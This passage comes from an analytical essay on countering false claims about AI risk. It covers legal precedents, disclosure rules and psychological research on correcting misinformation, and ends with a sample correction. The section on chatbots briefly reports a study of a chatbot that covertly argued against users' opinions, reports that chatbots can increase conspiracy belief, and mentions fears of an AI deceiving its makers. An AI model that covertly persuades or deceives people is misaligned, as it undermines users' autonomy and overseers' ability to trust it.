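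Reporters can reduce the risk of spreading falsehoods by checking separately for each claim whether experts disagree. Giving both sides equal space would be false balance in an article about whether companies are trying to build AGI, but not in one about the risk of extinction from AI. The article about extinction would be better if it also told readers how common each view is.

### What a court can prove

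The strongest precedent for using the law is *United States v. Philip Morris*, in which Allan Brandt testified. The Justice Department sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under the civil part of a law written to fight organized crime. It had to prove fraud, which meant showing that the companies had knowingly worked together to deceive the public.

In a 2006 opinion of nearly 1,700 pages, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive people about the diseases smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine and the danger of second-hand smoke. She also found that they had misled smokers into thinking "light" cigarettes were safer, and had marketed cigarettes to young people while denying it. This was a civil case, so nobody was convicted of a crime, although Baum writes that nine companies and two trade organizations were "found guilty". Kessler imposed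 no remedies on Liggett, the company that had stayed away from the Plaza Hotel.

An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. An earlier court decision had barred the government from taking the companies' past profits, so the most visible remedy was an order to publish corrections. The companies fought over the wording for years. The first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, 18 years after the government sued and almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

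Baum gave three reasons to expect the law to help less with superintelligence. Courts are slow, while AI changes quickly. Much of the truth about a future technology cannot be established as firmly as the link between smoking and cancer. Superintelligence might transform the world so much that existing legal systems no longer mattered. The last reason is the weakest, because a campaign of doubt would do its damage before anyone built a superintelligence, while courts still worked.

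His point about evidence is much stronger. Kessler could rely on medical research and on internal papers showing what the companies knew. A forecast is different because an executive who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at zero may be foolish but not fraudulent. A law against false forecasts would also need an official to decide which forecasts were false. Under a president who calls the danger of AI a hoax, that official might well prosecute the people giving warnings.

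California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company could break it by hiding a dangerous test result, but probably not by predicting that superintelligence will be harmless. It applies only to developers, so it doesn't cover investors, super PACs or influencers.

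The law had an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own published safety framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied, and that the framework's unclear wording had not been meant to require those safeguards for this model. A court could examine the dispute without predicting the future, because it concerned a written promise and a product that already existed.

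### What disclosure rules can reach

Disclosure rules avoid the problem of deciding what is true, because they require people to reveal who paid for a message and leave the audience to judge it. The same rule can therefore cover a secret payment to call AI harmless and the one Sabine Hossenfelder says she was offered to call it deadly.

American law already does this in some areas. The Federal Trade Commission expects anyone paid to endorse a product to say so clearly. But its powers concern commerce, and a post attacking "AI doomers" or defending chip exports usually expresses a political opinion rather than endorsing a product. So the influencers whose links led to Urban Legend could probably have left out any mention of payment without breaking the commission's rules.

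Election law has a similar gap. When the Federal Election Commission updated its rules for online advertising in December 2022, it did not require influencers to disclose that someone had paid them to post on their own accounts. A super PAC must report what it spends, but the report may name only the marketing agency it hired. California has required paid posters to disclose the payment since 2024, but only when they support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure, so a video warning Americans about China's technology would be exempt.

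Dark-money groups are harder to regulate. Federal lobbying law does not require them to report what they spend on persuading the public to pressure Congress. Lawmakers could require them to disclose both this spending and their donors, but courts would limit such a law. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organization whose members had good reason to fear for their jobs and safety. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors.

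A disclosure rule limited to large donations and paid posts would do less to expose ordinary supporters. It would have shown followers which posts about "doomers" were advertisements, and it might have settled whether any of OpenAI's money reached Build American AI. It would not address false claims that people make without being paid.

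## Correcting falsehoods that people already believe

Some false claims about AI will spread no matter what companies, journalists and lawmakers do. They are hard to correct because people can accept that a claim is false and still reason as if it were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and many have studied it using a story about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

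In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave American students a news story as a series of short messages. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) ran the same story online and describe it in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. A fire breaks out in a stationery warehouse. The sixth of 15 messages suggests that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. The thirteenth withdraws this and says the closet was empty. Readers then answer factual questions, such as what business the firm was in, and questions that require judgment, such as why the fire spread so quickly.

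Johnson and Seifert compared students who read this version with others who learned from the start that the closet was empty. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, but the first group blamed the paint and gas much more often. The effect size, d, was 1.52, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment with 44 French speakers and confirmed the result.

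The fire story is an extreme case. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65% of the people who read a plain correction of it acknowledged the correction and still used the false cause at least once. Only 22% did so with a story about a van crash. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that corrected misinformation kept a small average influence, a correlation of 0.05 where zero would mean none. The evidence is mixed when the falsehood is about a person. In the experiments in *Did he or didn't he?*, people read accusations against a fictional man that were then retracted, and they did not consistently keep holding the accusations against him. A critic who wrongly accuses a skeptic may therefore be able to undo some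 of the damage by retracting the accusation.

One explanation for why people keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected is that both the claim and the correction stay in memory, and the claim comes to mind more easily. Another is that people build a mental picture of what happened and don't fully revise it, because removing the false claim would leave the event without a cause. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) found strong support for the second explanation in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Their 435 participants read that a company had poisoned a town's water, and then read a retraction. A retraction from a credible journalist worked better than one from a dubious blogger, but only if readers learned who the source was before reading the retraction. A correction should therefore name a trustworthy source before giving the facts.

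The second explanation also implies that a correction should fill the gap it leaves, for instance by saying that the fire was arson. Several experiments have found that this helps. Connor Desai and Reimers could not confirm this in their first experiment, which had only 78 participants. Corrections reduced mentions of the paint whether or not they included the arson, and the difference between the two kinds of correction was too small to interpret.

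Walter and Tukachinsky report that corrections also work better when they come from the person who made the false claim, and worse when people heard the claim repeatedly or long before the correction. A brief acknowledgment of the AGI projects by Steven Pinker would therefore probably do more good than a longer correction by Seth Baum.

### Telling people what experts agree on

Baum's second 2018 paper for GCRI proposed four ways to correct falsehoods. The first was to build agreement among experts and then publicize it, which researchers call consensus messaging. Baum took the idea from studies of climate change, including *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015). They asked 1,104 Americans what share of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate, showed most of them a message about the actual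 consensus, and asked again. Estimates rose by 12.8 percentage points more among people who saw the message than in a control group.

Van der Linden and his colleagues called this belief a gateway because people who raised their estimate also became more convinced that climate change was real, and then more supportive of action. But these later effects were small. In their model, each extra point of perceived agreement adds 0.12 points to the belief that climate change is happening, on a 100-point scale. The message raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points, so it adds about 1.5 points to that belief. Through all the remaining paths in the model, it raises support for public action by about half a point.

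A much larger trial, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern among 10,527 people. The message substantially corrected their estimates of the consensus (d = 0.47), but it barely changed their beliefs about the climate (0.06 to 0.10), and its effect on worry (0.05) was indistinguishable from zero. It did not directly increase support for action. Adding that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis made no difference. The participants were online volunteers, two thirds of them with degrees, so the results may not hold for whole populations. Baum's hopes do get some support, because the message corrected more misperceptions among people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists, who had more to correct.

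Consensus messages can also lower people's estimates of scientific agreement. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, the average estimate rose from about 79% to 92% after a message reporting high agreement, and fell from 79% to 67% after one reporting relatively low agreement. Someone who wanted to manufacture doubt could therefore do so by citing a survey that shows relatively low agreement.

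There is no expert consensus to announce on the main question about superintelligence. Communicators could honestly report that more than half of the researchers in Katja Grace's latest survey saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. This would alarm people who thought AI researchers all dismissed the danger and reassure people who thought they all expected to die. Accurate information should do both, but that makes the figure a poor tool for pushing the public in one direction. Baum suggested starting with the fact that several groups are trying to build AGI, which doesn't require a survey of experts to establish because the companies say so themselves.

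### Affirming values and avoiding party politics

Baum's second method addresses people's reasons for wanting a claim to be false. Most people think of technology as a tool that humans control, and a machine that outperforms everyone could threaten their self-worth. AI researchers may also want to protect their field. When such wishes influence what people believe, psychologists call it motivated reasoning.

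His remedy was to affirm what people value before telling them something unwelcome. For example, one could praise the achievements of AI researchers and then explain why superintelligence may still be worth considering. He gave the same advice for talking to people who are worried about superintelligence. One could agree with them that extreme risks matter and then explain why superintelligence may not be such a large one.

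The evidence for this has weakened. Baum relied on a 2007 study in which people became less rigid in political negotiations after thinking about how they lived up to their own values. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together experiments by several separate teams, who used different exercises and measured political attitudes, factual beliefs and belief in conspiracy theories. The teams consistently found little effect. Courtesy is still a good idea because it has no downside and gives the listener less to resent, but it is unlikely to change many minds.

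Baum also suggested that, if researchers who accept the possibility of superintelligence are right, they should get better access to funding, journals and conferences. This could easily backfire, because if accepting the possibility brings grants, more researchers will say they accept it, and their agreement will be weaker evidence for the public. Critics of industry funding raise the same objection when companies reward convenient opinions.

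His last piece of advice on motives was to keep the subject nonpartisan. In 2018 he was encouraged that early bills on AI in Congress had sponsors from both parties. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that the issue could become tied to political ideologies, as climate change had, and that too many unreasonable alarms could make people stop listening to reasonable ones.

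Much of the first warning came true in September 2026, when the president called the danger a hoax and his officials made effective altruism a political enemy. Anyone correcting a false claim about AI can no longer assume that the audience has no party loyalty on the subject. Opinion has not fully split by party, since the super PACs on both sides of the AI fight support both Republicans and Democrats. But corrections about politics have generally worked less well than corrections about health. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 tests of corrections and found average correlations of 0.15 for politics and 0.27 for health.

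A critic can limit the damage by correcting one fact at a time. A Trump supporter can accept that American companies are trying to build AGI without rejecting anything the president believes, because Trump wants those companies to beat China. The same supporter is much less likely to accept the correction if it comes with an attack on the president. Corrections also work better when they fit the audience's view of the world, so a Republican who follows AI closely may be a better messenger than a scientist from Berkeley.

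### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, Baum's third method, takes its name from vaccines. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s. The message first warns people that someone may try to mislead them. It then shows them a weakened version of the false argument and explains what is wrong with it, so that they have an answer ready when they later meet the full version.

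*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) compared two warnings given before a story. A detailed explanation of the continued influence effect reduced people's reliance on the retracted claim but did not eliminate it. A reminder that facts sometimes go unchecked helped less.

In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether warnings could protect people from a real but misleading petition. More than 31,000 American scientists who doubted that people were warming the planet had supposedly signed it. Telling people about the 97% consensus raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points, but almost the whole gain disappeared if they then saw the petition. A brief warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third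 of the gain. A longer version preserved about two thirds. It added that some of the signatures were fake, including those of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science.

An inoculation can also target a technique instead of a particular claim. In 2017 experiments that Baum cites, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker used an old cigarette advertisement to show people how companies exploit unqualified experts. A misleading climate petition then had little effect on those people, although the warning had not mentioned the climate. This approach suits superintelligence better, because people can learn to recognize a hidden payment or a fake expert without anyone knowing how dangerous AI is. It would also protect them from anyone paid to frighten them about AI.

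Researchers have tried the technique outside the laboratory. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about tricks such as emotional language, scapegoating and false choices, and ran two of them as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, YouTube asked some viewers, and a control group who had not seen the videos, to identify the trick in a sample headline. About 22,600 people answered, and the viewers were right about 5% more often. In a 2025 trial on Instagram, a 19-second video improved people's answers by 21 percentage points, and the researchers could still detect an effect five months later. But only about 800 of the more than 375,000 people who were shown the video took that quiz.

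The protection people get from inoculation against misinformation usually fades. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that written and video inoculations could last about a month, while the benefit of an online game wore off faster. Reminders helped, mainly by refreshing people's memory of the lesson. Any campaign about AI would therefore have to repeat its message, which favors the groups with the most money.

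A more serious criticism is that inoculation may make people suspicious of everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed experiments with inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true news from false. A later meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that inoculation did improve this ability without making people more suspicious overall, though some of its authors had helped develop the method. The dispute matters for AI because a public that distrusts every confident statement would dismiss an honest warning as easily as a paid denial. Tests of inoculation messages about AI should therefore check that people still believe true claims afterward.

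The fire and van crash experiments give only weak support to Baum's idea that a correction should also explain why somebody spread the falsehood. When the correction of the fire story said that someone had lied, 50% of readers acknowledged the correction but still used the false cause, compared with 65% after a plain correction and 81% after one that blamed an honest mistake. In the van crash story, all three figures were between 18% and 25%. Calling a claim a lie may help a little, but it requires proof that someone lied.

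It may be better to rebut a specific false claim after people hear it than to warn them beforehand. Walter and Murphy found an average correlation of 0.38 for rebuttals and 0.16 for forewarnings. The comparison is not decisive, because a simple forewarning does less than a full inoculation, but it is a reason to doubt that preventing false beliefs is always much more effective than correcting them.

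### Explaining why a claim is false

Baum's last method is refutational text, which has the best record in classrooms. It describes a misconception, explains in detail why it is wrong, and then explains what is true and why. He thought it suited experts and students, because few people on social media or television have time for it.

He also warned against the plain message "X is false", because of the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. A 2005 study had found that repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false made them more likely, three days later, to remember it as true. The proposed explanation is that people forget the claim was called false but still find it familiar. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that, after reading a correction, some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

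Later researchers mostly failed to find either kind of backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found that none reliably backfired. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* cites failures to replicate the version that depends on familiarity, and according to its title, reminding people of the falsehood helps instead. Connor Desai and Reimers likewise cite evidence that a correction works better when it explicitly repeats the false claim.

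*The Debunking Handbook*, a short guide to correcting misinformation, changed its advice accordingly. The first edition, in 2011, warned readers about backfire effects. The 2020 edition, by 22 researchers, says these effects are rare and shouldn't deter readers from correcting falsehoods. It recommends stating the fact, warning once that a myth is coming, explaining how the myth misleads, and stating the fact again. So Baum's advice to explain why a claim is false still holds, but not his advice to avoid saying "X is false".

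Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work on scientific topics. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.19, not statistically significant). Critics led by L. H. Butler objected that this number combined how much a correction reduced a false belief with how much of the belief survived. A zero would mean that the two were equal, not that the correction had done nothing. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the measure but agreed that corrections have an effect, which was 0.39 when taken alone. They also saw signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished, so the true figure may be lower.

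Real-world misinformation is also harder to correct than stories made up for experiments, which people haven't spent years believing. Walter and Murphy found that the effect of corrections, expressed as a correlation, was 0.48 for made-up stories and 0.14 for real-world misinformation.

### Conversations with an AI

A refutation works best when it answers a person's own reasons for believing the falsehood, which is hard to do for millions of people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a language model could do it. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued with each person for three rounds, answering that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's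 claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the AI to argue without using facts.

This effect is stronger and lasts longer than that of most corrections. But *The As-If Machine* (2026) notes that chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, so how well the method works depends on the chatbot's instructions. It also requires people who are willing to argue with the chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against people's opinions on universal basic income whenever the subject came up had little effect on those opinions over eight weeks. A single conversation in which an AI argued openly moved people's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

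People have good reasons to distrust a chatbot's answers about AI risk. The companies that build the leading chatbots have spent money on AI politics and would gain or lose from new rules. A skeptic could dismiss a warning of catastrophe from Anthropic's model as advertising, or reassurance from OpenAI's model as lobbying. People who fear that an advanced AI might deceive its makers have even less reason to trust an AI's statement that it is safe. Asking several companies' models would help only a little, because the models are trained on much of the same text.

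People may still trust such a machine too much. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people the same policy message and told them that an AI wrote it, that a human expert wrote it, or nothing about its author. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. A warning may work better than a label. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before talking to a language model that was trying to change their minds, and in one study others also learned the model's specific motives.

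A sensible user would treat a chatbot's opinion on AI risk like that of a paid speaker and check its evidence against other sources. It is easy to check a claim that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but there is nothing comparable to look up for a claim that superintelligence will probably be safe.

### Messages about AI risk

Experiments on AI risk have mostly tested how to make people more or less worried, rather than how to correct false beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues got more concern from messages about jobs and mental health. Field's short readings did not clearly change experts' opinions.

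A live event seems to have had more effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then discussed his arguments and common objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. The two men reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among 89 people who answered before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

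The survey had no control group and covered only about half of the audience, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The bigger problem is that nobody can say whether the audience became better informed. The audience started far above the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey, and the event moved it even further from them and made it more confident. Whether this was education or a false alarm depends on whether Soares is right, which the audience survey can't show.

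The same is true of methods that make a danger more vivid. *The As-If Machine* describes a system in which people work with an AI to write a story about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. Such a story could help someone take a real danger seriously, but it could also make an unlikely one seem just as immediate.

### A sample correction

The claim that nobody is trying to build AGI is a good candidate for the handbook's method, because anyone can check it. A correction might read:

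> OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said for years that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, and both are doing so. You may still hear the myth that nobody is working on AGI because the idea makes no sense or would never make money. Some thoughtful people do doubt that AGI is possible, but that doesn't mean nobody is trying to build it. A survey in 2017 had already counted 45 AGI projects around the world. Experts disagree about when any of them will succeed.

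The correction begins and ends with the fact and mentions the myth once. It also explains, as a bare denial would not, how an intelligent person could come to believe the myth. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible might assume that nobody would attempt it. The correction doesn't mention Pinker or his motives, and readers can accept it and still think that the projects will fail.

The same form fails for the claim "superintelligence will not be dangerous". The correction would have to begin by stating as fact that superintelligence will be dangerous, which nobody has established. It would then have to explain the mistake behind the claim, but supporters such as Yann LeCun and John Searle reach it by quite different arguments. Critics have replied to these arguments, but their replies are not corrections because the dispute is still open. If a fact-checker presented one as a correction and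 the skeptics turned out to be right, readers would have good reason to distrust the fact-checker's next correction, even a sound one about AGI projects.

A fact-checker can still use the same form to correct false statements about what AI researchers believe, because the correction can begin and end with a fact from Grace's surveys.
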